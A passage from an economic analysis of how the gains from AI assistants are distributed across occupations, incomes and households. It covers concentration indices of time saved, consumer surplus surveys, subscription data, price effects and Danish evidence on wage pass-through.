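One way to check is to merge the two groups, which assumes that technicians and professionals gain equally per worker. The merged group has 40.6 percent of jobs, 83.6 percent of the gains and a midpoint rank of 0.68. The index falls from 0.44 to 0.30, a drop of about a third. If technicians gain half as much per worker as professionals, the index is 0.35. The bias is not slight under either assumption.

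Managers' gains, by contrast, may be undercounted. The survey that Anthropic (2026) linked to usage records suggests that managers mostly use Claude for tasks other than management, so much of the time they save is counted as time saved by professionals. If managers gain as much per worker as professionals do, and technicians still gain nothing, the index rises to 0.53. If all three groups gain equally per worker, it is 0.37.

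Low-paid workers' hours can also be counted in the professional group, as with the shop worker who asked Claude for code. Moving a tenth of the professionals' hours to service and sales workers would lower the index from 0.44 to 0.35. No one knows the right size of these corrections, because the records list tasks, not jobs. But the index is well above zero in every version, so the conclusion that the gains go disproportionately to better-paid occupations is much more reliable than any particular value of the index.

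Claude's unusual user base adds to the uncertainty. Fan and Nguyen write that the index doesn't depend on Claude's market share, but this is true only if people use other assistants for the same mix of tasks. They acknowledge that Claude has attracted more software engineers than its competitors have. Claude's users also live in richer households than users of the other large services do, so the index for all AI assistants is probably lower. Including business software could raise it, because computing tasks make up about 51 percent of business software traffic.

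### What a saved hour is worth

The index of 0.44 weights every hour equally, while Fan and Nguyen's dollar total values a professional's hour at more than twice the hour of someone in an elementary occupation. The right measure depends on who keeps the hour and what the analyst wants to know.

If an employer fills the saved hour with other work, the wage is a reasonable starting point for valuing it. Transport economists have long used the wage to value time saved on business trips, and an annex published by Britain's Department for Transport lists the conditions this requires. Among other things, markets for goods and labour must be competitive, small amounts of time must be easy to put to use, and all the freed time must go into work instead of leisure. If the conditions hold, the hour is worth the wage plus the other costs of employing someone. Fan and Nguyen leave out those other costs.

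These conditions often don't hold when AI assistants save time. A receptionist who gains four minutes between two visitors may have no way to use them, and a lawyer who finishes a contract an hour early may go home. That hour is then free time, and the lawyer gets its value. British planners have used one standard value for everyone's time outside work, though they accept that richer people would pay more to save an hour.

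Valuing each group's hours at its wage, instead of valuing all hours equally, makes the gains look more concentrated. Professionals then account for 87 percent of the value and managers for 7 percent, and the index rises from 0.44 to 0.50. Lazer and colleagues also found in their Northeastern survey that valuing hours by income increases the skew.

An analyst measuring well-being should also consider that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Economists describe how much more with the *elasticity of marginal utility*. If it is 1, doubling someone's income halves the value of an extra dollar to them. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which sets out how the British government evaluates projects, assumes an elasticity of 1 and cites other estimates of 1.3 and 1.5.

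With an elasticity of η (eta), and using wages as a rough stand-in for income, the weight on a saved hour is

wage × wage^(−η) = wage^(1 − η).

If η is 1, the wage cancels out and every hour counts the same. An analyst who valued hours at wages and then applied the Treasury's assumption would therefore also get the simple index of 0.44. If η is 1.5, a low-paid worker's hour counts for more than a professional's, but the index falls only to 0.40 because low-paid workers save so few hours.

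### Gains relative to pay

As with Indonesia's school subsidies, the better-off can gain more in dollars even when the poor gain more relative to what they have. To see whether AI's gains widen relative gaps, an analyst can compare the concentration index of the gains with the *Gini index* of pay, which is the same calculation applied to pay. If everyone gained the same percentage of their pay, the two would be equal.

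Kakwani introduced this comparison in 1977 to measure whether taxes take a larger share of income from the rich. The *Kakwani index* is the concentration index minus the Gini index, and it is positive for a tax that does so. A positive index for a benefit means that the rich gain more as a share of their income, so the benefit widens relative gaps.

The Gini index of pay between the nine American groups is 0.21. The gains valued at wages have an index of 0.50, so the Kakwani index is about 0.30. The gains are more concentrated than pay because an hour valued at someone's own wage is the same percentage of weekly pay for everyone, and professionals save more hours. If the average worker saved one hour a week, the table implies 3.6 hours for a professional, 39 minutes for a clerical worker and 17 minutes for a service or sales worker.

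The technicians matter here as well:

| Measure | Nine groups | Technicians merged with professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour valued equally | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Hours valued at own wage | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Own wage, adjusted for an elasticity of 1.5 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Gini index of pay between groups | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Kakwani index (second row minus fourth) | 0.30 | 0.16 |

The Kakwani index stays positive but falls by almost half. How occupations are coded makes more difference than whether hours are valued equally or at wages.

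### Poorer countries and the trend over time

Fan and Nguyen find that AI's gains tilt towards better-paid occupations in nearly every country, and most strongly in poor countries. Their index for February 2026 is mostly between 0.35 and 0.55 in Western Europe and North America, but 0.78 in Kenya, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania.

Much of this difference comes from the mix of jobs in the workforce rather than from how AI is used. Suppose that only professionals use AI in two countries, and that they are the best-paid group in both. The index is then 1 minus professionals' share of jobs. If that share is 20 percent in one country and 3 percent in the other, the index is 0.80 in the first and 0.97 in the second, although the pattern of AI use is identical. The printed formula and the standard one agree in such cases, so the error in the printed formula doesn't explain the very high values.

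Anthropic's privacy rules probably push the index up further in countries with few users. They remove a task from a country's data if too few conversations there match it. As a result, 29 percent of conversations in the country data have no task, compared with 3 percent in the global data. If a small country has hundreds of conversations about software but only a handful about each of many other tasks, the software conversations stay in the data and most of the others drop out. In 20 of the 81 countries with data for all three dates, every remaining conversation fell into a single occupation group.

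The index fell in 23 of those 81 countries between August and November 2025, and in 43 between November and February 2026. Fan and Nguyen found that it fell slightly faster where English is an official language. They suggest this is because AI models have learned more from these countries' laws, textbooks and business documents, but they didn't measure this. The difference was only about 0.004 over three months, on an index that is often above 0.8.

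The average wage attached to AI-assisted tasks is falling too. Fan and Nguyen, using American wages throughout, estimate that the annual wage of the occupation matched to a typical conversation fell 5.5 percent, from $82,353 in January 2025 to $77,845 in February 2026. Computing's share of conversations fell by 4.9 percentage points, while education gained 4.1, sales 2.7 and office work 1.6. Fan and Nguyen conclude that AI is spreading to lower-paid occupations. But changes in personal use and programmers' move away from chat could explain much of the fall, as with Anthropic's own wage figures.

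The estimated value of the saved time rose from $1.2 trillion a year in August 2025 to $2.7 trillion in February 2026. Fan and Nguyen attribute the increase to AI reaching occupations with many more workers, but their formula for value doesn't include the number of workers in an occupation. By their calculation, about 84 percent of the growth after November came from an increase in conversations. They inferred the number of conversations from monthly visits to Claude's website, which rose from 176 million to 288 million. The rise in visits shows that Claude became more popular, but not which workers benefited.

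### What averages by occupation hide

All of these indices assign the same gain to everyone in an occupation group. But 8 percent of workers accounted for half the hours saved in the Northeastern survey, and occupation explains less than a fifth of the variation in who uses AI.

Suppose a company has ten clerks, who save 10 hours a week in total, and ten better-paid analysts, who save 30. The concentration index calculated from the two group averages is 0.25. If the best-paid five people in each group account for all the hours their group saves, the true index is 0.50. If the worst-paid five account for them all, the true index is zero, although the group averages are the same.

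The same test on the American table gives an index of 0.23 if all of a group's gains go to its worst-paid members and 0.66 if they all go to its best-paid. Both calculations assume that every professional earns more than every technician, and so on down the table. But many electricians earn more than many teachers, so the true index could lie outside this range.

Evidence from within occupations doesn't settle which end is closer to the truth. In Denmark, people who had used ChatGPT for work earned slightly more than colleagues in the same occupation who hadn't, which would raise the index. Early experiments found that weaker performers often gained more from each use, which would lower the index if those workers are also paid less. Assuming equal gains for men and women in the same occupation probably overstates women's gains, because women were only 12 percent of the Claude users in Anthropic's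 linked survey sample.

Better data would record each person's occupation, pay and hours saved, so analysts could rank individuals directly. Lazer and colleagues' survey comes closest to this. Even with such data, wages would be a poor measure of the value of the personal conversations that make up much of AI use.

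## Counting gains at home and through prices

Counting only the hours saved at work misses the time people save by using AI at home, where there is no wage to put a value on it. It also misses the effect on prices. People may pay less for goods and services that AI makes cheaper to produce, whether or not they use AI themselves.

### What users would accept to give AI up

Economists measure a product's benefit to its users by *consumer surplus*, what the product is worth to them minus what they pay for it. They can estimate it by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the product for a while. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, someone who gives up a $20 subscription also saves the $20, so the payment they ask for is already net of the price. Subtracting the subscription price again would count it twice.

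People find it hard to name such a figure, so researchers make each person a single offer to accept or refuse. Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, applied this approach to free digital goods. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, then applied it to AI by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month in return for a randomly chosen sum. Because the sums are random, the share of people offered $50 who refuse it estimates the share of all users who value a month of AI at more than $50.

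Collis has published the results behind the first estimate:

| Offer for one month | Share who would rather keep AI | Amount added to the average value |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 55.9% | $0.78 |
| $3 | 50.6% | $1.07 |
| $7 | 46.5% | $1.94 |
| $20 | 42.1% | $5.76 |
| $55 | 28.4% | $12.34 |
| $150 | 27.5% | $26.55 |
| $400 | 12.2% | $49.63 |

The average value per user is the area under the curve that these shares trace. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the area between each offer and the one before it. The calculation joins the points with straight lines and assumes everyone would keep AI if offered nothing. These areas add up to $98 a month. The median is only a little over $3, because about half of users would give AI up for that amount.

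Multiplying $98 by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives $97 billion, the figure for 2024 that Collis and Brynjolfsson published in the Wall Street Journal. They compared it with about $7 billion of American revenue from the same tools, in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Collis concluded that consumers got about 93 percent of the gains, or 97 / (97 + 7). This calculation counts all revenue as a gain to the companies, despite their large costs, and leaves out anyone whom AI made worse off.

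For the 2026 paper, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers:

share who keep AI at offer *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(α + β ln *p*)),

where the data determine α and β, and the median value is e^(−α/β). Between July 2025 and March 2026, the mean rose from $98 to $124.50 a month and the median from about $3 to about $11. Total surplus rose from $116 billion to $172 billion a year. The lab's latest estimate, for July 2026, is $183 billion. The number of users had grown since March, but the average value per user had fallen slightly.

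The estimate for 2024 was probably too high. The later paper dates the $98 valuation to July 2025, and a small survey in December 2024 found a median of 52 cents.

The newer totals are uncertain too. In March 2026, 12 percent of respondents refused even $500, and the calculation values their use at $500. If they had all required $1,000, the mean would be about $60 higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and the respondents were online volunteers. A quarter had access to a paid subscription, sometimes through an employer, while bank records suggest that only 2 or 3 percent of American households pay for one. The sample may therefore include unusually keen users, who would raise the average.

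The surplus also overlaps with gains at work. Nearly half of the respondents used AI for their jobs, and the offer covered all their AI use. Adding the $172 billion to the value of hours saved at work would count some benefits twice.

### Why money valuations favour the rich

Like hours saved at work, consumer surplus is concentrated among a few people. Even if each is valued at only $500, the 12 percent who refused the highest offer account for $60 of the $124.50 average, or almost half the total.

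The payment a person would accept to give up AI depends partly on how much they need the money. Suppose a cleaner who earns $25,000 a year would accept $30 a month, and a surgeon who earns $250,000 would want $150. In unweighted dollars, the surgeon's surplus is five times as large, but it is 0.7 percent of annual income, compared with 1.4 percent for the cleaner. Under the Treasury's assumption that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the cleaner gains twice as much well-being.

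Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that higher-income users were somewhat less likely to accept an offer than other users of the same age, sex, race, education and type of area. When they also controlled for how people used AI, the difference halved and could have been due to chance. The first comparison is more useful for incidence analysis, since frequent use is one way richer people may gain more. But the paper doesn't report surplus by income group, so an analyst can't calculate a concentration index from it.

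### What households did with the time

Browsing records show what people did rather than what they say they would accept. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) uses records from 2021 to 2024 from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households that had agreed to let the research company Comscore track their browsing. A language model classified 160,000 websites as productive (such as education, job search and shopping sites), leisure (such as games and social media) or mixed.

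Blank and colleagues used each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to measure its exposure, meaning the share of its browsing time that went to sites ChatGPT could largely replace. They then compared how browsing changed between 2022 and 2024 among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area. Comparing ChatGPT users with other households instead would be misleading, because someone who has just lost a job might start using ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites, without one causing the other.

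A one-unit increase in exposure, measured in logarithms, raised the chance of using ChatGPT by 1.9 percentage points and leisure browsing by about 2.9 percent. If exposure affected leisure only through ChatGPT, the effect of using ChatGPT is

0.029 / 0.019 ≈ 1.5 in logarithms,

which means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing. This is the same kind of division that converted access into use in the Argentine experiment. Time on productive sites, including ChatGPT itself, barely changed.

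Blank and colleagues interpret this as time freed from online chores. When households spend more time online for other reasons, such as rain, their productive browsing also grows, though less than their leisure browsing. If ChatGPT users had followed that pattern, their productive browsing would have grown about 2.8-fold. Because it stayed flat, the researchers infer that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient, depending on the assumptions.

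The records don't directly show freed time. Productive browsing didn't fall, and total browsing on home computers rose about 3.5-fold, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced time spent offline, on phones or on other devices that the study didn't track. Such a large effect is surprising because ChatGPT accounted for only 0.4 percent of browsing time at the end of 2024. The estimate is very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval for leisure browsing of about 1.1 to 18 times the original amount.

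Something other than ChatGPT could also explain part of the result. Many of the sites that ChatGPT can replace are for students. A teenager who used study sites in 2021 may have left school by 2024 and had more time for games. The researchers controlled for the broad types of sites each household visited and found no significant difference in trends during the year before ChatGPT's release, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. I'm more confident in the direction of the finding than in its size.

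There is stronger evidence that people used ChatGPT for chores and study. In the half-hour periods when they visited it, they spent about 80 percent of their browsing time on productive sites, compared with about 55 percent for similar households that never used it.

Blank told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that households didn't seem to be spending the extra time learning new skills. An incidence analyst should still count an extra hour of television as a gain if the viewer wanted it.

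By the end of 2024, 20.3 percent of high-income households had used ChatGPT on a home computer, compared with 14.3 percent of middle-income and 13.3 percent of low-income households. A year earlier, the shares were 12.0, 8.1 and 7.1 percent. Blank and colleagues describe a widening divide. The gap between high- and low-income households grew from 4.9 to 7.0 percentage points, though the ratio between their rates fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The figures leave out phones, which may be the main way some poorer households go online.

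### Free and paid versions

Two people counted as ChatGPT users may be using quite different products. According to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*, OpenAI's plans in spring 2026 included a free version with limits on use, an $8 plan with more messages, a faster $20 plan, and a $100 plan. Anthropic offered a free version of Claude, a $17 plan with more memory and higher limits, and a $100 plan. A fixed price takes a larger share of a poorer household's income. Paying $20 a month uses about 1 percent of a $25,000 income and 0.1 percent of a $250,000 one.

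Few households pay. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) found that about 3 percent of the bank's customer households paid for AI services in early 2026, and that the median payment was $20 a month. About 60 percent of paying households spent $20 or less, while 7 percent spent more than $100. The bank PNC estimated incomes from deposits and divided its customers into thirds. PNC's *Consumer Health Check* (2026) gives these shares with a paid subscription:

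| Household income | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lower third | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Middle third | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Upper third | 1.2% | 3.0% |

PNC's April edition put the overall share at 2 percent. Households in the upper third were about five times as likely to pay as those in the lower third. Use is much less unequal. In the Ipsos survey, adults in the upper income group were about 1.7 times as likely to use ChatGPT each week as those in the lower group.

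PNC reports that the gap between the shares of the upper and lower income thirds that paid for AI grew from 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points, although the share rose slightly faster in the lower third (173 percent) than in the upper third (153 percent). Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* reports that about 5 percent of cardholders with incomes of $150,000 or more paid for AI in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 2.4 to 3.7 percent in lower income groups. The two datasets cover different customers and divide incomes differently, so their only common finding is that richer households pay more often. Bank of America Institute also found the highest share of paying households above $125,000, but median spending grew fastest among households with $75,000 to $125,000.

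Like OpenAI's consumer data, card records miss subscriptions that employers buy, so they may understate the gap in access to the better versions.

Paying for AI doesn't necessarily add much to what someone gains from it. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Kirby Plessas, who spends $40 a month on ChatGPT and Gemini but thinks the free versions are good enough for most people. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, access to a paid plan added only $2.90 a month to the median valuation. But that figure compares people who used AI equally often, so it leaves out any gain from being able to use AI more. It is also net of the price for people who pay for their own plan.

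Brian LeBlanc, an economist at PNC, told CBS News that AI companies will eventually have to cover the cost of their services and that this may be the cheapest time to use them. If investors are paying for free use in the meantime, part of users' surplus is a transfer from investors.

### How price changes reach households

When AI lowers a firm's costs and the firm cuts its prices, customers gain in proportion to what they spend on its products. For small price changes, a household's gain as a share of its total spending is

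gain = Σ (share of budget spent on a product × percentage fall in its price).

This slightly understates the gain, because people can buy more of whatever becomes cheaper. A price rise enters the formula as a negative number.

Suppose AI lowers the price of accounting and legal services by 10 percent and the price of insurance and banking by 4 percent. One household spends $30,000 a year and another spends $120,000.

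| | Price fall | Poorer household's budget share | Richer household's budget share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants and lawyers | 10% | 1% | 4% |
| Insurance and banking | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| **Gain as a share of spending** | | **0.34%** | **0.60%** |
| **Gain in dollars** | | **$102** | **$720** |

The richer household gains more in both senses because it buys more of the services that became much cheaper. A fall in food prices would probably help the poorer household more relative to its spending, because food is a larger share of its budget. An analyst therefore needs to know which prices AI affects, as well as the average fall.

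Someone who replaces a $200 tax adviser with a free chatbot also gains, but that gain belongs in the consumer surplus from the chatbot and should not be counted again as a fall in the price of tax advice.

### Little evidence that prices have fallen

There is very little evidence so far that AI has lowered the prices households pay. The main studies are surveys of what firms expect to charge, and their results conflict.

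*The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (Ropele and Tagliabracci, 2026) uses a Bank of Italy survey, from the third quarter of 2024, of firms with at least 50 employees. Firms that used AI expected to raise their prices by less than other firms did. But only about 11 percent of firms used AI, and the survey's definition of AI included cloud computing and robotics, so the result may have little to do with AI assistants.

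A larger and more recent survey suggests the opposite. *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, by Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues, covers about 6,000 firms in 12 countries. In December 2025, the 7 percent of firms that made significant use of AI expected their prices over the next year to rise by about 0.85 percentage points more than non-users did. Lighter users' expectations didn't differ from non-users'. The researchers suggest that heavy users may be passing on the cost of AI, selling better products or gaining market power. These firms also expected faster sales growth, so AI may not be the reason they expected larger price increases.

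Even when costs fall, customers may not get the full benefit. *When AI Gets Cheaper, Do Prices Follow?* (2026) simulated markets where algorithms learn to set prices. Average prices fell after every cost cut, but generally by less than costs did. The simulation tested only one size of cost cut, and it can't show how real firms behave. In a real case, French restaurant customers received only 13.6 percent of a tax cut.

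AI can also raise prices. Economists at Oxford Economics argued in February that it was adding to inflation through electricity prices, data centre investment and rising share prices, according to Euronews' *How AI is forcing central banks to rethink inflation and rates* (2026). Higher electricity prices burden poor households more because electricity usually takes a larger share of their budgets.

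Suppose the firms' savings were worth 10 and 4 percent of their prices, but customers received only 13.6 percent of those savings. For the two households above, the gains would shrink to $14 for the poorer one and $98 for the richer one. If electricity also became 5 percent more expensive, the increase would cost the poorer household $60 a year if electricity took 4 percent of its budget, and the richer one $90 if it took 1.5 percent. The poorer household would then lose $46 overall, while the richer one would still gain $8.

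## Testing whether saved time reaches workers' pay

Firms have so far passed on little of their savings from AI to customers. The workers whose time AI saves may have gained more, and one way to test this is to check whether their pay has risen. The best evidence, from Denmark, shows no rise. But that doesn't settle who benefits, because saved time can help people in ways that don't affect their pay.

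### Where a saved hour can go

| What happens to the hour | Who gains | Where it would show up |
|---|---|---|
| The employer pays more | Worker | Payroll records |
| The worker goes home earlier on the same pay | Worker | Records of hours, if they are accurate |
| The work gets easier, or breaks get longer | Worker | Surveys |
| The worker produces more, and the firm keeps the proceeds | Owners | Company accounts |
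| The worker produces more, and the firm cuts its prices | Customers | Price data |
| Checking and managing the AI uses up the time | Nobody | Surveys |

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed Danish workers in late 2024 about what they did with the time that AI chatbots saved them. Of those who saved any, 85 percent spent some of it on other tasks and 29 percent did more of the same task. Only 7 percent took longer breaks and 6 percent had more leisure. These are shares of people, who could give several answers, rather than shares of hours. Still, most of those who saved time gave at least part of it back to their employer. Twenty percent of users also said chatbots had made their job more satisfying.

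Part of the saved time probably goes to work that AI creates. About 35 percent of the new AI-related tasks that workers described involved checking AI output or making sure AI use followed the rules, and another 26 percent involved fitting the tools into existing work. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, about 10 percent had extra work because of chatbots, mostly monitoring and responding to students' use of AI.

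It isn't clear how widespread this reorganisation is. *From Exposure to Adoption* found no detectable effect of AI use on whether European workers reported gaining or losing tasks because of technology. The questions in the Danish survey were specifically about chatbots, which may have reminded people of small changes.

### How a productivity gain affects pay

Even in a perfectly competitive market, workers who become more productive don't necessarily earn more. Suppose AI lets everyone in an occupation produce *g* percent more per hour. Labour is the only cost, and competition keeps the price of the product equal to that cost. If hourly pay changes by *w* percent, then for small changes:

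1. The product's price changes by *w* − *g* percent.
2. Customers buy η(*g* − *w*) percent more, where η is the elasticity of demand for the product, written here as a positive number. (It has nothing to do with the η used earlier for well-being.)
3. Employers need η(*g* − *w*) − *g* percent more hours, because each hour now produces more.
4. Workers offer ε*w* percent more hours, where ε is the elasticity of labour supply.

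Setting the hours that employers need equal to the hours that workers offer gives

*w* = *g*(η − 1) / (η + ε).

Pass-through to pay is therefore (η − 1) / (η + ε). If ε is 1 and AI makes workers 3 percent more productive, the results are:

| Elasticity of demand (η) | Pass-through to pay | Change in pay | Change in price | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | One third | +1% | −2% | +1% |
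| 1 | Zero | 0% | −3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | Minus one third | −1% | −4% | −1% |

How saved time affects workers' pay depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Companies might order far more custom software if it were cheaper, so demand for programmers could grow even as they became more productive. But most people need only one tax return a year, however cheap it is. If AI lets accountants prepare returns faster, there is less work for them, and their pay falls.

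An occupation's pay also changes less, in either direction, when people can move into or out of it more easily. With η at 2, pass-through is one half if nobody can move (ε = 0) and one sixth if ε is 4.

In this model owners get nothing, because competition forces the price down to cost. In the last row, where pay falls by 1 percent, customers receive the whole productivity gain plus the pay that workers lose. So weak or negative pass-through to pay doesn't by itself show that employers kept the money.

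The formula describes the average worker in an occupation, while many studies compare people who use AI with colleagues who don't, and the two can give opposite answers. Suppose half of all translators use AI and become 10 percent more productive, so the average gain is 5 percent. If η is 0.5 and ε is 1, average pay falls by 1.7 percent. But in a competitive market translators earn a rate per page, so users' pay rises by 10 percentage points relative to non-users' pay. Users' pay rises by 3.3 percent and non-users' pay falls by 6.7 percent. A study that compared the two groups would find a large benefit from AI even though average pay fell.

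### When employers have power over pay

Most workers aren't paid for each piece of work they finish, and most can't change jobs as soon as a better offer appears. Economists therefore expect a firm and its workers to share the gain from saved time, in proportions that depend on bargaining and on how easily the workers could leave.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), an earlier version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard cite two estimates from before chatbots. David Card and colleagues reported that between 5 and 15 percent of a change in a firm's productivity reaches its workers' pay. Balke and Lamadon, using Swedish records, estimated that workers' pay reflects 10 percent of a change in their firm's productivity and 26 percent of a change in their own.

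If a worker who earns $60,000 a year becomes 3 percent more productive, the gain is worth $1,800 a year. At the rates Card and colleagues reported, $90 to $270 of that would reach the worker's pay. At the Swedish rate for individual workers, $468 would reach it.

Theories of pay also differ on whose pay AI should change. If employers compete hard for staff, workers who teach themselves to use AI should earn more, because they can take that skill to another firm. An employer's own investment in AI shouldn't raise their pay. But if employers have power over pay and give everyone in the same job the same wage, pay should change for everyone at firms that adopt AI, and users won't earn more than non-users in the same firm. An analyst needs to test both possibilities.

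### The Danish study

Humlum and Vestergaard's study can test whether saved time reaches workers' pay because it links a survey to payroll records. In late 2024 they invited 115,000 workers in the same 11 occupations as their first survey, and about 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. The payroll records give each person's monthly earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

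Only about a fifth of those invited completed the survey, so the researchers checked whether keen AI users were more likely to answer. They offered prizes of different sizes to randomly chosen groups. Larger prizes brought in more people, but the share of respondents who used AI hardly changed.

The study defines a user as anyone who had ever used a chatbot for work. It compares users with non-users whose employers didn't encourage chatbot use, using the same before-and-after method as studies of staged roll-outs.

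Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users in the same occupation, and other users earned about 4 percent more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release and neither grew afterward, so a simple comparison of users' and non-users' pay might wrongly credit AI with the difference.

Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that chatbots had about zero effect on earnings, hourly wages and hours, and their confidence intervals rule out average effects above 2 percent. They also found no gain in earnings for people who used chatbots daily, started early or saved more than an hour on the days they used them. Total pay and employment didn't change at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The theories predict raises for these users or at these workplaces.

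One criticism is that Danish pay is slow to respond. Collective bargaining covers about 82 percent of Danish workers, compared with about 12 percent of Americans, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. But many Danish agreements let each firm set actual pay. Nearly all software developers covered by collective agreements have their pay set locally, while 96 percent of teachers have theirs set centrally. The study found no systematic difference between the two occupations, although its estimates for single occupations are much less precise.

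ProMarket also objects that comparing users with non-users misses changes that affect a whole region or industry. This is a serious problem in principle, as in the translator example. Humlum and Vestergaard answer it partly with a market model in which users can affect non-users only if AI changes the users' pay or their employers' hiring. Since neither changed, they conclude that any wider effect must be small. But they infer productivity from pay. If AI made users more productive and employers didn't pay them more for it, as theories of employer power allow, the calculation would wrongly show no productivity gain that could spread to non-users.

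Their other evidence is more convincing. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked and all pay in Denmark stayed at about 20 percent, and 99.5 percent of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their earnings.

### The people who changed occupation

The only measure that changed was the kind of job people had. By December 2024, users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4 percent of a full-time job relative to non-users. This suggests that more users had recently moved into their occupation. The earnings of users who switched occupations grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers between November 2022 and December 2024. About 3 of the 12 points came from moving to occupations with higher average pay.

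These figures fit the idea that AI helps people enter better-paid work but don't establish it. The comparison group for the 12 points is everyone else who had a job in both months, most of whom stayed in the same occupation. People often change occupation because they have a better offer, with or without AI. A fairer comparison would be with people who switched occupation but didn't use chatbots.

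The definition of a switcher may also inflate the figure. It includes any chatbot user who had a job in both November 2022 and December 2024 and worked more hours in their 2024 occupation at the later date than at the earlier one. A student who went from a part-time office job to a full-time one in the same occupation would count as a switcher, and her earnings would jump because of the extra hours. The survey also covered only people who were in one of the 11 occupations in 2024, so it left out someone who lost a marketing job and became a delivery driver.

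### What the study rules out

Danish users estimated that they saved an average of about 3 percent of their working hours. If the true effect on pay is at most 2 percent, then at most two thirds of the gain reached their pay. The study therefore rules out full pass-through for the average user, but its results are consistent with a raise of up to $1,200 for a worker who earns $60,000.

If firms shared the gain from AI with workers at the usual rates, pay would rise by only 0.15 to 0.8 percent, well below the 2 percent limit. So the Danish result doesn't show that workers received less of the gain from AI than they usually receive from other improvements. A study would need to be several times more precise to detect such a difference.

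The 2 percent limit also depends on how the researchers handled trends. Users' pay was already growing slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT, and the main estimate subtracts this difference. But the researchers measured the trend over the whole period, including the two years after the release, so the estimate can also subtract part of an effect that builds up slowly. They acknowledge that this happened with changes of occupation, where the same method gave an estimate of 1.3 percent of a full-time job instead of 4 percent. Their month-by-month estimates for pay, which don't subtract the trend, rule out only effects above 3 percent, which is about the share of time the average user saved.

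Daily users provide a stronger test. The researchers counted an answer of 15 to 60 minutes saved per day as 37.5 minutes, which is 7.8 percent of an eight-hour day for someone who uses a chatbot daily. Daily users' pay did not rise noticeably, as it should have if employers had passed on savings of that size in full.

Self-reported savings are the weakest part of the calculation. If workers overestimated and the true average was 1.5 percent, an upper limit of 2 percent on the pay effect wouldn't rule out full pass-through. But a small overestimate wouldn't explain the result for daily users.

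These findings don't show that owners gained, because the researchers had company accounts only up to 2022 and couldn't test whether profits rose. Some of the saved time may have gone into easier work or checking AI output, and some may not have been saved at all.

### The earlier estimate of 3 to 7 percent

A widely quoted claim that only 3 to 7 percent of workers' productivity gains reach their pay comes from the 2025 version of the paper. The figure is based on the survey rather than the payroll records. Workers estimated how much time chatbots saved them and how much chatbots had changed their earnings, and Humlum and Vestergaard measured how much reported earnings rose with reported time savings. For example, if workers who reported saving an extra 10 percent of their hours also reported an extra 0.5 percent in earnings, pass-through would be 5 percent.

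Such a slope is probably too low if people make random mistakes about the time they save, because those mistakes weaken any relationship between the two answers. Workers may also not know why they got a raise, since a manager who promotes someone for finishing projects early is unlikely to mention the chatbot. The researchers urged caution because the payroll data weren't precise enough to check the figure.

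The 2026 version leaves the 3 to 7 percent estimate out of its abstract and main text, but it reports that 97.7 percent of users said chatbots had made no difference to their earnings. Users reported an average gain of 0.05 percent where employers didn't encourage chatbots and 0.19 percent where they did. Dividing these by the average time saving of 3 percent gives about 2 to 6 percent, so the workers' answers still suggest very little pass-through. The new version also widened the limit on pay effects from 1 percent to 2 percent, although it added six months of data. Combining the old 1 percent limit with the newer results would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

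### Pay in exposed occupations

The Danish records end before the AI agents of late 2026 existed. Some studies use later data, but they compare occupations or industries rather than users and non-users, so it is harder to tell whether AI caused the differences they find.

The most pessimistic American result comes from the investment firm Apollo. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), Sania Edlich and Torsten Slok compared pay in 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and measured exposure to AI from records of Claude use. According to Fortune (2026), only 11 occupations counted as highly exposed. After 2023, real wages in those occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in occupations with low exposure, while employment didn't change significantly. Apollo estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or about $4,800 each.

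The loss seems to fall mostly on lower-paid occupations. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* gives the gap as 10.7 percent in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, 5.4 percent in the next and 4.0 percent in the third, with no significant gap in the best-paid quarter. If these figures come from the same 11 exposed occupations, each quarter contains fewer than three on average, so one unusual occupation could produce most of the pattern.

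Slok (2026) suggests that companies are capturing the productivity gains by holding down wages. That is possible, but the simple model also predicts slower wage growth when customers don't buy much more of a product as it gets cheaper, and in that case the customers gain. Showing that companies captured the gains would require evidence on profits and prices.

When pay changes in an occupation exposed to AI, AI may not be the cause. Brookings warns that AI exposure can be correlated with other differences between occupations, such as over-hiring during the pandemic and suitability for remote work. Both could plausibly explain slow wage growth in technology jobs after 2023. Claude records also don't reliably show which occupations use AI.

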